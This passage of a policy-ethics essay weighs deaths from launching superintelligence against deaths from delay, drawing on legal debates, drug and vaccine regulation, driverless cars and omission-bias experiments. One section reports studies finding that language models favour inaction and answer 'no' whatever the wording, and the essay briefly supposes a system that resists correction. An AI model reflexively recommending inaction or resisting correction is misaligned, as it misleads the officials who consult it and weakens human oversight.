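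The rule also makes the waits slightly too long. People who die of disease during the wait can no longer be killed by the launch, and with a high doing weight the rule counts this in favour of waiting, as if their deaths had spared the developer some guilt. Few defenders of the doctrine would accept that reasoning. Removing this effect shortens the waits by at most about two years.

Bostrom left future generations for later work, which is a much larger omission. Häggström objects that Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to publish now and what he postpones, since misaligned superintelligence may arrive before the rest of the analysis. The reader who rebuilt Bostrom's model tested what would happen if people now alive were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% starting risk and 10% yearly progress, the wait rose from 8 months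 to 11 years, and remaining life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008. A doing weight would have to be about 70 to delay the launch as long.

Someone who cares only about humanity's survival doesn't count ordinary deaths, so the downside of waiting is the chance that something else destroys humanity first. If that chance is 0.1% a year and the risk from superintelligence falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when that risk reaches about 0.9%. From a starting risk of 20%, that takes 29 years.

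## Whether a government can say it only allowed the deaths

The doctrine of doing and allowing changes the launch date only if whoever sets the date may count deaths from a launch more heavily than deaths from delay. A private company can appeal to the doctrine to justify this. Some legal scholars think a government cannot, because it is equally responsible for the deaths its policies cause and the deaths a different policy would have prevented.

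### Eighteen murders

The best-known argument for this view concerns the death penalty. In *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, Sunstein and Vermeule (2005) started from a statistical study which found that each execution in the United States prevents about 18 murders. Other experts rejected the finding, and Sunstein and Vermeule did not vouch for it, but they asked what would follow if it were true. A state that chose life imprisonment over execution would spare one murderer and leave about 18 other people to die. Many opponents of the death penalty would reply that an execution is a killing, while failing to deter a murder is only an omission. Sunstein and Vermeule thought this reply might work for a private person but not for a government.

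Sunstein and Vermeule's first reason was that governments cannot avoid acting. Suppose a government can fight murder with package A, which contains prison sentences and programmes against reoffending, or with package B, which adds executions. If it keeps package A, even by leaving old laws in place, it has chosen that package and the deaths that come with it. Similarly, when a court rejects a homeowner's complaint about a factory's smoke, it gives the factory a right to pollute. Sunstein and Vermeule also imagine an absolute monarch who writes every rule about homicide, and they call it farcical for her to claim a private person's freedom not to get involved when her subjects murder one another.

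Their second reason was that the usual grounds for the distinction do not apply to officials. People who injure others may show a worse character than people who fail to help, but an official's character is a poor test of a policy. A general duty to help would take away much of a private person's freedom, but officials lose no freedom of that kind when citizens ask them for protection against rape or deaths at work. A government is also not a bystander when its citizens kill one another, because its laws partly influence what murderers decide to do.

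The argument seems to fit superintelligence well. If a country has no law against building it, the police and courts will protect the developer's buildings and contracts from interference. On Sunstein and Vermeule's view, the government has given the developer a right to endanger the public, much as the court gave the factory a right to pollute. A subsidy would differ from permission only in its effects, such as how much it hastened the launch. Whether the government permitted, funded or banned the work, it would have to count the deaths on both sides equally.

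Rejecting the distinction between doing and allowing harm would not tell the government which policy to choose. Sunstein and Vermeule say that rejecting it only begins the analysis, since a large road-building project predictably kills some workers and may still be worthwhile. They could also assume that 18 lives would be saved for each one taken, whereas nobody has a reliable ratio for superintelligence. But under their argument, the government cannot blame the deaths entirely on the company if it permits a launch, or entirely on disease if it bans one.

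### What a government intends

In the same issue of the *Stanford Law Review*, the legal scholar Carol Steiker replied in *No, Capital Punishment Is Not Morally Required* that the argument fails for punishment. She did not dispute that a government is a distinctive kind of moral agent. But she thought Sunstein and Vermeule's argument also required giving up the distinction between killing someone on purpose and merely knowing, or risking, that people will die. She added that execution is a form of punishment, and punishment can be unjust in ways that a count of deaths leaves out. Without these limits on what a state may do, she warned, it might have to adopt punishments more brutal than execution, or hurt a murderer's innocent relatives, if this would deter enough crime. Another reply, *Killing in Good Conscience*, also objects that the reasoning would justify other injustices by the state.

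Youngjae Lee's *Deontology, Political Morality, and the State* (2011) quotes an example that Steiker used to show why purpose matters. A mother fails to protect her child from her boyfriend, who murders the child. Since she had a duty to protect the child, she cannot excuse herself by calling her failure an omission. But the seriousness of her crime depends on her state of mind. It is negligent homicide if she should have known of the danger but did not, reckless homicide if she knowingly ignored a substantial risk, and second-degree murder if she was practically certain that the child would die. It is first-degree murder only if she wanted the child to die.

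Steiker's objections are much less help to a government deciding about superintelligence. Banning it does not punish patients, and licensing it does not punish the people it might kill. Neither policy aims at anyone's death, so the distinction between purposeful and other killing does not favour either one. By that distinction, a government would act wrongly if it held back cures so that fewer people would live to draw their pensions.

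The mother's case is more useful for judging individual ministers. A minister who approves a launch despite credible evidence of a 10% risk resembles the mother who ignored a substantial risk. A minister who bans the launch may also know that people could die as a result, but she cannot be practically certain, since the system might have failed or killed them. Each minister's guilt would depend on whether she had a good enough reason for risking other people's lives.

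The philosopher David Enoch raised a more general doubt in a 2007 article, "Intending, Foreseeing, and the State". He argued that even if it matters whether a private person intends a harm or merely foresees it, there are strong reasons to doubt that the distinction matters in itself when a state acts. It is also hard to say what a state intends. Suppose 60 of a parliament's 100 members vote to ban superintelligence, 25 because they fear extinction, 20 to protect jobs and 15 to hurt a foreign company. A patient who dies because of the ban has the same complaint whichever of these purposes counts as the state's.

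Lee thinks philosophers could probably work out what it means for a state to intend something, but doubts that the answer would excuse the state. In his example, an owner who burns a Picasso for fun behaves worse than one who carelessly entrusts it to an unreliable courier. But a thief might plan to take 19 other Picassos out on a yacht in a storm, and agree to return them only if the owner burns the one he has left. The owner can't decide what to do just from knowing that burning a painting is worse than neglecting one.

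### A police officer on the road to the shore

*Doing, Allowing, and the State* defends the distinction for governments. It accepts that states act whatever they choose, but denies that this makes all their choices alike. A driver whose car has swerved onto the pavement must turn the wheel to avoid hitting a pedestrian, but if he fails to turn and hits her, he has still killed her. Similarly, a state must pay for judges and inspectors to avoid jailing innocent people, but if it jails one anyway, it has done something to him that it does not do to the victim of a burglary. Only one of Sunstein and Vermeule's two packages includes killing people, though both involve government activity.

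The paper also argues that a state does not authorise everything it fails to forbid or prevent, especially when it holds back out of respect for someone's rights. Other people's decisions also usually limit the state's share in a harm. On this view, a government with no law against superintelligence would merely allow the harm a company did.

The claim that a government only allowed the deaths becomes less accurate as the government gets more involved. A regulator that examines a system and licenses its release has done more than leave the company alone, particularly if the company could not have gone ahead without the licence. A government that pays for the computers at least enables what follows. If it runs the project itself, it does whatever harm the launch causes.

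State-run geoengineering is a closer comparison than the death penalty. Some scientists have proposed cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight into space, which might reduce the dangers of climate change overall but harm some people. In a passage quoted by CO2-removal news, the philosopher Brian Berkey (2014) discusses what follows from David Morrow's view. On that view, a state that went ahead would do harm to some people, while one that refused would merely allow climate change to harm others, so going ahead would be justified only if it greatly reduced the overall risk. A government that launched its own superintelligence would need a similarly large reduction in risk, if the distinction between doing and allowing harm applies to governments at all.

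Lee doubts that the distinction between doing and allowing harm matters this much for a government, because a government owes its citizens protection. In his adaptation of the novel *Sophie's Choice*, a prison guard offers to free five children if Sophie shoots another prisoner, Bruno. If the children are strangers, the duty not to kill may mean that she must refuse. If they are her own children, and Bruno murdered her husband and went unpunished, Lee thinks it is far from obvious that she must. He concludes that the distinction matters most between strangers and matters less when one person has a duty to protect another. Even so, he denies that a father may kill a stranger to obtain organs for his five dying children.

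*Doing, Allowing, and the State* puts a police officer in the place of Foot's driver. Rescuing people is the officer's job, yet she may not run over the person on the road to save the five from drowning. Her role gives her extra reasons both to help citizens and not to harm them, so the balance between the two duties stays the same. And nobody can acquire a duty to violate other people's rights, just as a promise to a friend cannot oblige anyone to rob a third person.

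The police officer's case is a better analogy for launching superintelligence than Sophie's, because the person on the road, like most people a launch endangers, has done nothing to lose the protection others have. A government also owes its citizens protection from both disease and dangerous machines, so its duty to protect them does not by itself favour an early launch. Most of the people at risk would be foreigners, since only about 4% of the world's population lives in the United States. On this view, the US government's special duty to American patients would not permit it to do more harm to the other 96%.

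Lee also thinks Sunstein and Vermeule's argument proves too much. In 1995 Congress repealed the national speed limit, and a later study attributed 12,545 road deaths over the next ten years to the repeal. If every policy that leads to deaths is a killing, Congress killed those people, and an absurdly low speed limit might be a moral duty. Sunstein and Vermeule could answer that they would also weigh the benefits of faster travel. But hardly anyone who supported the repeal would let the government shoot 1,250 people a year to get everyone else to work sooner. People seem to distinguish deaths a government inflicts from deaths it tolerates, even when the number and the benefit are the same.

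So a government that never approved or funded a lethal system might truthfully say that it only allowed the deaths. This would be a poor defence if it had heard credible warnings and could have stopped the launch, for the same reason that the mother in Steiker's example cannot call her failure a mere omission. A government that enforces a ban also owes people an explanation. Lee argues that because the state forbids private punishment, it must justify its use of force to the people subjected to it, for instance by proving guilt beyond reasonable doubt. By analogy, a government that stops both developers and patients from acting on their own judgement should show them its evidence of danger and review that evidence as it changes.

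### Thalidomide and the drugs that came late

Governments have long made smaller decisions of this kind about medicines. The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. The drug caused severe malformations, often shortened or missing limbs, in more than 10,000 children worldwide. It left the West German market in late 1961.

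In the United States, the application to sell the drug went in September 1960 to Frances Kelsey, who had joined the FDA a month earlier. By law, the manufacturer could start selling after 60 days unless the agency objected. Kelsey kept asking for better evidence of safety, and became more worried when she read that the drug had damaged some patients' nerves. She did not yet know about the malformations. The manufacturer complained about her to her superiors, but withdrew its application in March 1962, after the danger became clear. President Kennedy gave her a medal that summer, and in October Congress began to require proof that new drugs worked.

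Kelsey probably spared thousands of families. West Germany had around 5,000 affected children by common estimates, and about four times as many babies were born in the United States. If American women had used the drug as widely, the number there might have reached 20,000. Instead, the FDA counted 17 cases, most of them caused by samples the manufacturer had given to doctors before approval.

But a reviewer who asks for another year of evidence about a good drug does just what Kelsey did, and no injured children will show that she made a mistake. Alexander Schmidt, who headed the FDA in the 1970s, complained that he could not find one case in which a congressional committee had investigated a failure to approve a drug, while hearings about approvals had been too frequent to count. An official who delays a drug can therefore expect much less blame than one who approves a bad drug, even if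 more people die because of the delay.

The best-known estimate of those lives is Dale Gieringer's, published in the *Cato Journal* in 1985. He estimated that American delays led to between 21,000 and 120,000 deaths per decade, while stricter American rules might have prevented 5,000 to 10,000 casualties. The Cato Institute, which publishes the journal, campaigns against regulation, but the method is a more serious problem. The total depends on a few very valuable drugs and on how soon doctors would have prescribed them. It is also hard to count the dangerous drugs that companies never submitted because they expected the FDA to refuse them.

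Later research on a faster approval system also suggests that speed saved more years of life than it lost. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees, which paid for more reviewers. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that quicker approval had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. As an extreme upper limit, they put the loss from drugs later withdrawn as unsafe at about 56,000 years. But the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that year that drugs approved just before the FDA's new review deadlines were more likely to run into safety problems later. Both findings may be right, because hiring more reviewers shortens the wait without lowering the standard of evidence, whereas rushing a decision saves time by accepting more risk.

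Patients can also change the incentives. In October 1988 AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters and accused it of letting people die while promising drugs were still in trials. The agency soon widened access to experimental treatments. People with AIDS knew they were ill and which drugs they wanted, and they could find one another. But most people who would die because of a delay to superintelligence are healthy today and do not know what treatment they will need.

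### The vaccine suspensions of March 2021

On 11 March 2021 Denmark suspended AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine after reports of blood clots. Within a week Germany, France, Italy and Spain did the same. German regulators knew of seven cases of a rare clot in the veins of the brain, three of them fatal, among 1.6 million people vaccinated.

The European Medicines Agency announced on 18 March that the vaccine's benefits still outweighed its risks, and most of the large countries resumed using it within days. Some 20 million people in Britain and the European Economic Area had received the vaccine by then. The agency had reviewed 25 cases of unusual clotting, nine of them fatal. But among people under 50, it had found 12 cases of the brain clot within a fortnight of vaccination, when it would have expected between one and two.

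Meanwhile, infections were rising in much of Europe. The physicist Davide Faranda and colleagues modelled the suspensions in France and Italy and found that they would lead to far more deaths than the clots would have, even under worst-case assumptions about the side effects. The suspensions may also have damaged confidence in the vaccine. In a YouGov poll later that month, most people in Germany, France and Spain considered it unsafe. It is hard to tell how much of this came from the suspensions and how much from news of the clots, which would have spread anyway.

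Later assessments gave more support to the regulators who had worried about young people. In April the Winton Centre in Cambridge compared the vaccine's benefits and risks over 16 weeks in a place with little infection. Among 100,000 people in their twenties, the vaccine would cause about 1.1 cases of serious harm from clots and keep 0.8 people out of intensive care. For people in their sixties, the figures were 0.2 and 14.1. Many countries then reserved the vaccine for older people, and Denmark, which had few infections and other vaccines to offer, stopped using it. Doctors had also learnt to recognise the disorder and to avoid a common blood thinner that might make it worse.

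So a complete halt was probably a mistake for a 70-year-old German and might have been right for a 25-year-old Dane. Regulators could treat the two differently because each dose is given to one person. A government could not launch a superintelligence only for the old, even though they have the most to gain from an early launch.

### Cars slightly better than drivers

Driverless cars are a closer analogy to the timing problem, because they can improve while people wait. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND, compares allowing the cars on American roads when they are only 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. The scenarios vary in how quickly the cars spread and improve. Over 30 years, early release saved more lives in nearly all of them, and hundreds of thousands more in some.

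Early release did so well partly because some 40,000 people a year die on American roads, so even a small improvement saves many lives, and partly because cars can improve through use. But if cars that were 10% safer did all the driving, they would still kill 36,000 people a year, and a company's software would have been driving each time. The 4,000 people saved each year would never know they had been saved. If the public forced the cars off the road because of the crashes, much of the benefit would disappear.

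Developers have not really tested this option, because the best driverless cars now seem much more than 10% safer. In 2025 researchers at Waymo, the Google sister company that runs driverless taxis, reported on 56.7 million miles without a human driver. They found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on similar roads, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. By September 2025 the taxis had driven 127 million miles, and Waymo still reported around 90% fewer serious crashes. Waymo made these comparisons itself, and its taxis work in selected cities. Human drivers in America cause slightly more than one death per 100 million miles, so even 127 million miles was too short a distance to show reliably how the taxis affect deaths.

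Single accidents still have large effects. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a taxi run by Waymo's rival Cruise. The taxi struck her and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because it accused the company of withholding footage, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business the following year. In January 2026 a Waymo taxi hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. The child's injuries were minor, but federal regulators opened an investigation. They were right to do so, though they did not investigate every human driver who hit a child that month.

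### When officials wait too long

Suppose a new drug will save 1,000 people in the next year if it is sound. There is a 5% chance that it has a hidden flaw, which would kill 5,000 people before anyone noticed, and another year of tests would find the flaw. On average, approving the drug now would save 950 people and kill 250, so an official who counts all deaths equally should approve it. But if she expects ten times as much blame for each death from the drug as for each death from delay, she will weigh the 250 deaths as if they were 2,500 and ask for more tests. She would do the same at any ratio above 3.8, even if the public didn't realize that it was encouraging her to let 700 more people die on average.

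Whether the official is too slow depends on the doctrine. If killing is four times as hard to justify as letting die, her caution may be justified, and psychologists who call such a preference omission bias would be wrong to treat it as an error here. However, patients usually choose to take a drug and hope to benefit from it, as do willing recipients of a vaccine. If the doctrine protects people's say over their own bodies, it gives much less support to an official who protects willing patients than to one who protects bystanders. But a car also endangers people who never agreed to ride in it, and a superintelligence could endanger everyone.

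The damage in these precedents is also limited, which may not be true of superintelligence. Regulators can withdraw a drug or order cars off the road, leaving most people unharmed. In the drug example, even the flawed version kills only 5,000 people. If a government delegates broad power to a system that resists correction, it may be unable to take that power back, and the first failure could kill everyone. Early release of driverless cars helps partly because engineers can learn from each crash, but a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to learn from it. Developers can still learn from weaker systems with narrow powers, and for those systems the record of drugs and cars is a fair warning against waiting for near perfection.

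Unequal blame might not even make officials cautious about the largest danger, human extinction. A drug regulator is slow because she fears having to explain at a Senate hearing why she approved a harmful drug. The same fear could delay an AI system that might kill thousands, since there would be survivors to hold a hearing. But if an official approves a system that kills everyone, no one will be left to blame her, while an official who refuses can expect immediate complaints from companies and patients.

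## How people judge harm by action and harm by delay

A drug official who expects the public to blame her more for deaths she causes than for deaths she allows is probably right. In experiments, people on average judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful failures to act. Psychologists call this omission bias when they regard it as an error. In some experiments, people judge how wrong an act was, how much blame or punishment it deserves, or whether it caused the harm. These judgments are relevant to culpability. In other experiments, people say what they would do themselves, and their answers are more directly relevant to deciding when to launch a superintelligence.

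### A vaccine that kills fewer children than the disease

Parents deciding whether to refuse a risky vaccine face a small version of the timing problem. In *Reluctance to vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) studied this choice by asking students to imagine being parents or voters. They told 53 undergraduates about a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the disease completely, but its side effects would kill some children, not necessarily those the disease would have killed. The students had to give the highest number of vaccine deaths at which the government should still make the vaccine compulsory.

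Someone who counts all deaths equally should tolerate up to nine. Only 9% of the students went that high, while 57% gave a figure between one and eight, and 23% would tolerate none.

When the researchers added that the vaccine would kill only children whom the disease would have killed anyway, 68% tolerated more deaths than they had before, and 47% tolerated nine. So most of them had objected to killing a child who would otherwise have lived, and not simply to a dangerous injection. This is close to Kamm's point about what victims lose. A failed launch is more like the original vaccine, since most of the people it killed would otherwise have lived for years or decades.

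In a second experiment, 28 students made vaccination decisions for an imaginary one-year-old of their own and for a state considering a vaccination law. On average, they would accept about 5.5 vaccine deaths per 10,000 for their own child and 5.8 for the law, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These students held a government to about the same standard as a parent.

Ritov and Baron also told the students that some children were especially vulnerable to the vaccine, but that no available test could identify them. The overall risk was the same, yet the average for their own child fell to about 4.4. Similar information about the disease made no significant difference, and a third experiment with 30 students gave the same pattern. People seem to worry more about what they don't know when they are about to act. If so, they will give more weight to doubts about whether a superintelligence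 is safe than to doubts about how many patients will die without it. The students' reluctance was hard to justify because they could not get the missing information, whereas a developer often can get it by waiting.

In the last experiment, 40 students said how many children the flu would have to kill before they would vaccinate. Dividing their average answer by the number of vaccine deaths gives the implied doing weight. The last column shows how many years that weight would add to the wait in Bostrom's timing model if the risk from superintelligence falls by 10% a year. Ritov and Baron did not calculate the weights or the added years.

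| Vaccine deaths per 100,000 | Average flu deaths per 100,000 needed to vaccinate | Implied doing weight | Years added to the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,584 | 258 | 20 |
| 100 | 4,316 | 43 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 10,693 | 11 | 2.3 |

A few very large answers may have pulled these averages up, but the same students still gave very different weights depending on the number they started from. The answers in the second experiment imply a weight of less than two, which would add under three months to the wait. People do not seem to have a stable figure for how much worse killing is, so nobody can calculate a launch date from their answers.

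### Harm by silence

Vaccine decisions involve fear and arithmetic as well as morality. In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) asked 57 students to judge a simpler case. John, a club tennis player, is about to face the professional Ivan Lendl in a final. He knows that Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the restaurant's house salad dressing contains it. In one version, John recommends the dressing. In the other, Ivan orders it himself and John says nothing. John hopes in both versions that Ivan will fall ill, but 65% of the students judged his silence less immoral than his recommendation. In a second story, a witness to a car accident either lies to the police or lets them blame the wrong driver, and 68% judged her silence less immoral than the lie.

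Many students explained their ratings by what John had caused. Of the 26 who judged his silence more leniently and answered clearly about causation, 22 said that he played a smaller part in Ivan's illness when he kept quiet, and that this was a good reason for the difference. One wrote that John doesn't plant the seed, "he just lets it grow". When asked to imagine themselves on a jury, 34 of the 57 students would make John pay more if he had recommended the dressing than if he had kept quiet.

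Perhaps the students suspected that a man who speaks up wants the harm more than one who stays silent. To test this, Spranca and colleagues gave 36 people a version in which John is just about to recommend the dressing when Ivan orders it. They changed the witness's story in the same way. Of the 35 people who thought the intentions were equal in at least one story, 12 still judged the action worse, and nobody judged the silence worse. The share who judged the action worse was about a third, down from two-thirds in the first experiment. The researchers also changed how they asked the question, so the drop may not be entirely due to intention.

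In another of their stories, a soldier wants to avoid a difficult mission, and a radio message ordering him to go is on its way. In one version, the antenna points the wrong way and he leaves it alone. In the other, his body is blocking the antenna and he stays where he is. He does not move in either version, yet 14 of 27 people thought it worse to block the signal, which would have got through without him. A government that enforces delay by banning a rival's cure resembles the soldier who blocks the signal, because patients would have received the cure without the government. A laboratory that never builds the system is more like the soldier who leaves the antenna alone. This evidence is thin, though. In a follow-up, only seven of 32 people clearly drew the same distinction.

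Critics suspected that such results appear only when people see the versions side by side. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, therefore showed 313 Americans just one version of each story. People who read about the harmful action still judged it more immoral than others judged the harmful inaction, by 0.45 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings vary) in the tennis story and 0.47 in the accident story. They also awarded the victim more compensation, by 0.53 and 0.40 standard deviations respectively.

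The people who read about an action also rated it as more intentional, by 0.28 and 0.58, although the actor's thoughts were the same in every version. They rated causation slightly higher too, but Jamison and colleagues measured it by asking whether John "understood that his behavior would affect Ivan", which is closer to a question about knowledge. Their results are therefore better evidence about intention than about causation.

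### Blame and choice

In *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) asked 332 online volunteers to rate harmful acts and omissions on a scale from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). In one pair of stories, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man from a footbridge in front of a runaway boxcar, which slows it and saves five people. Jeff could pull a lever to stop the man from falling, but lets him fall to save the five. The volunteers rated Evan's action 0.7 points less permissible than Jeff's omission.

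In all six such pairs in the study, people rated the action as less permissible. The gap ranged from 0.26 to 1.69 points, or 0.13 to 0.84 standard deviations. It varied so much between these stories about everyday accidents that using the average to predict how people would judge a launch would be rash.

*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022) gives the most thorough estimate of that average. It combined 21 samples from 13 articles and found that people judged actions more harshly than omissions by 0.45 standard deviations overall (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen judgment of an action will be harsher than a randomly chosen judgment of an omission about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

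The figure is uncertain. Some of their tests suggested that journals had favoured positive results, though the difference remained after most corrections for this. An earlier version of the analysis, which Yeung presented in *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, had the same number of samples but gave 0.80.

The most important result for superintelligence is that the difference was larger for judgments of wrongness and blame than for decisions. For decisions, it can be small. In an experiment by Spranca and colleagues, 48 people rated two options for an infection that had a 20% chance of causing brain damage. They could do nothing, or use a treatment that would prevent that damage but had a 15% chance of causing brain damage itself. People preferred to do nothing in only 13% of the comparisons. When the researchers swapped the two risks, making treatment the riskier option, people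 preferred treatment in 2%. The results were similar whether people imagined being the doctor, the patient or a public health official.

Most people chose the smaller risk even when they had to act to get it. Someone could blame a reckless launcher more than a reckless delayer and still choose the same launch date as someone who blamed both equally. People who held the middle view would behave this way, but that doesn't show the view is right.

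Real decisions may differ from imagined ones. For *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, Asch, Baron and colleagues sent 200 surveys about whooping cough vaccination to subscribers of a magazine that had published articles on both sides of the question. Jamison and colleagues describe the results as evidence that the laboratory findings extend to real parents. But they also report that critics, such as Connolly and Reb in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, doubt the vaccine studies. Some parents may refuse any risk of death on principle, and asking parents simply whether they would vaccinate might be more accurate than asking a series of questions about probabilities.

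People do not always prefer inaction. Ritov and Baron mention earlier work in which people favoured action when the decision-maker was responsible for those affected. If that holds for governments, voters might be less forgiving of an official who lets patients die than of a company that does the same.

People's judgments also depend on how a decision turns out. Baron and Ritov found in *Reference points and omission bias* that people always judged an action worse than an omission when the result was the worse of two outcomes, but that the difference shrank or reversed when the result was the better one. In one case in Ritov and Baron (1995), *Outcome Knowledge, Regret, and Omission Bias*, people thought more highly of changing a production process than of leaving it alone, until they learned that leaving it alone would have worked even better. A developer whose launch succeeded might therefore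 get more credit than one who waited, but lose that extra credit if people learned that a later launch would have saved more lives.

### Advice from language models

People now also take moral questions to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models' answers to 22 dilemmas with those of a representative US sample of 285 people. The models were more altruistic than the people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. When weighing costs and benefits conflicted with following a moral rule, the models usually endorsed inaction, and their preference for it was stronger than people's. A preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, lists the models as GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3.

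In a second study, with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues again found the preference for inaction. They also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" in moral dilemmas, even when a change of wording meant that "no" recommended the opposite course. People did not do this. A minister who asked such a model whether to release a system might get a "no", and might also get a "no" if she asked whether to keep it back. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, Maier advises against relying on the models uncritically.

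It is hard to tell how much of the models' caution reflects a moral view. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) re-examined earlier studies and found that models' answers could change when only the labels changed, from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that the earlier findings about models' moral judgments did not hold up. Cheung and colleagues did, however, find the preference for inaction in two studies and with different ways of asking.

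The models they named are now several generations old, and developers can change such tendencies through training. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) later tested ChatGPT and Anthropic's Sonnet through their ordinary websites, using the same wording and rating scales that people had received. When a model declined to answer, the researchers told it to pick one of the options. This makes the comparison with people cleaner, but refusals also matter in practice, because an official who gets no advice may well leave things as they are, which before a launch means waiting.

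### Bias or insight

Psychologists who call the preference for inaction a bias are partly making a moral assumption. Spranca and colleagues say they see no moral difference between acts and omissions when intention, knowledge and outcome are the same. Quinn and Woollard think there is a difference, and an experiment based on the assumption that there is none cannot refute them.

Ritov and Baron argue for their view with a case in which someone must either kill five people or let ten die, and chance picks the victims from the same population either way. Everyone in that population is safer if she kills the five, so everyone should want her to do it. Bostrom's comparison with surgery appeals to the same idea, and both arguments leave out consent.

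A judgment that changes when nothing important has changed would be a better sign of bias. Wording affects moral judgments in general. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, which combined 146 experiments with nearly 50,000 participants, compared positive and negative descriptions, such as "lives saved" and "lives lost". The wording shifted people's judgments by 0.50 standard deviations, or 0.22 after a correction for publication bias. Even the smaller figure is about half the average difference between judgments of acts and omissions. People may therefore judge the same pause differently depending on whether the deaths from delay are called a "foregone benefit" or killings.

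Most of the evidence also suggests that people keep the preference after they notice it, which counts against its being a careless mistake. The students in the tennis study saw the versions next to each other, wrote down their reasons and still judged the action more harshly. Cushman and colleagues showed people pairs of stories that they had judged differently and asked them why. For the pairs that compared an action with an omission, 81% of the explanations could account for the judgments, and only 2% denied that there was any moral difference. For the pairs that compared an intended harm with a side effect, only 32% of the explanations were adequate, and 17% denied any difference.

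People can state the rule that a harmful action is worse than a harmful omission, and they endorse it. But Cushman and colleagues did not ask them to explain why the rule holds, and note that people might be unable to. According to Cushman and Young (2011), a person's judgments can fit a philosophical principle even if she never reasoned from it.

A more charitable reading is that people judge harmful actions more harshly because of real differences they have learned about in ordinary life. Someone who injures another person usually means to, knows what will happen and controls whether it does, while someone who fails to help may not have noticed the danger. Ritov and Baron accept that such differences justify a harsher view of most harmful actions, but think people are mistaken to apply it when the differences are absent.

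Some of those differences are absent from the choice about superintelligence. Neither an honest launcher nor an honest delayer intends anyone's death. A launcher may think disaster unlikely, whereas a developer who holds back a system that probably works can be fairly sure that people will die for lack of it. Control is a better reason to judge the launcher more harshly, because she decides whether the new danger exists. So even if the intuition is usually sound, anyone who relies on it to blame a launcher more has to show that she had more control, knew more or intended worse.

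An experiment could test whether people judge acting and not acting differently out of insight or bias by holding intention, control and certainty equal and varying only whether the person acts. If the difference disappeared, people were responding to those other features, which would favour insight. If it remained, researchers could change a detail that should not matter. Suppose one developer presses a button to start its system at noon, and another sets a timer that will start it at noon unless somebody cancels it. Both developers start the system, and both would do harm on Foot's account and on Woollard's. If people blamed the second much less, that would favour bias. If they blamed the two about equally, the results of both tests would be what defenders of the doctrine expect, though people can also hold a false belief consistently.

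### A survey about deaths from delay

The experiments with vaccines, salad dressing and boxcars do not show how people would judge a company that withheld a superintelligence. A survey could test this by giving each participant one of three stories. In the first, a company launches its system early and the system kills a million people. In the second, a company holds back a system that would have saved a million people. In the third, a government forces the company to hold back that system. The victims' ages, the decision-maker's motives and the odds she knew beforehand should be the same in every story. The death toll should stay well short of extinction, because people might condemn an extinction mainly for the loss of future generations.

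Half of the participants should learn what happened and half should learn only the odds, since knowing the outcome can change people's judgments. All of them should rate how wrong the decision was and how much blame it deserves, and say what caused the deaths. They should then choose a launch date from a list that shows each date's risk of catastrophe and expected deaths from waiting. The researchers should also repeat the questions with a thousand deaths instead of a million, because the answers of Ritov and Baron's students implied such different weights at different death tolls.

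The researchers would need about 80 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.45 standard deviations between two versions. To detect a difference half as large, they would need more than 300 per version, or close to 1,900 in total for the three stories, each told with and without the outcome. They should recruit enough old and seriously ill people to compare their answers with everyone else's, since these people are the most likely to die during a pause.

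If participants blamed the launcher more than the company that waited, but chose the date with the fewest expected deaths, the distinction between doing and allowing harm would affect how they assigned blame but not which date they chose. If they chose a later date, the number of extra deaths they accepted would roughly measure how much weight they gave the distinction. If they blamed the government as much as the launcher, supporters of a ban could not assume the public would see deaths from delay as ones the government merely allowed.
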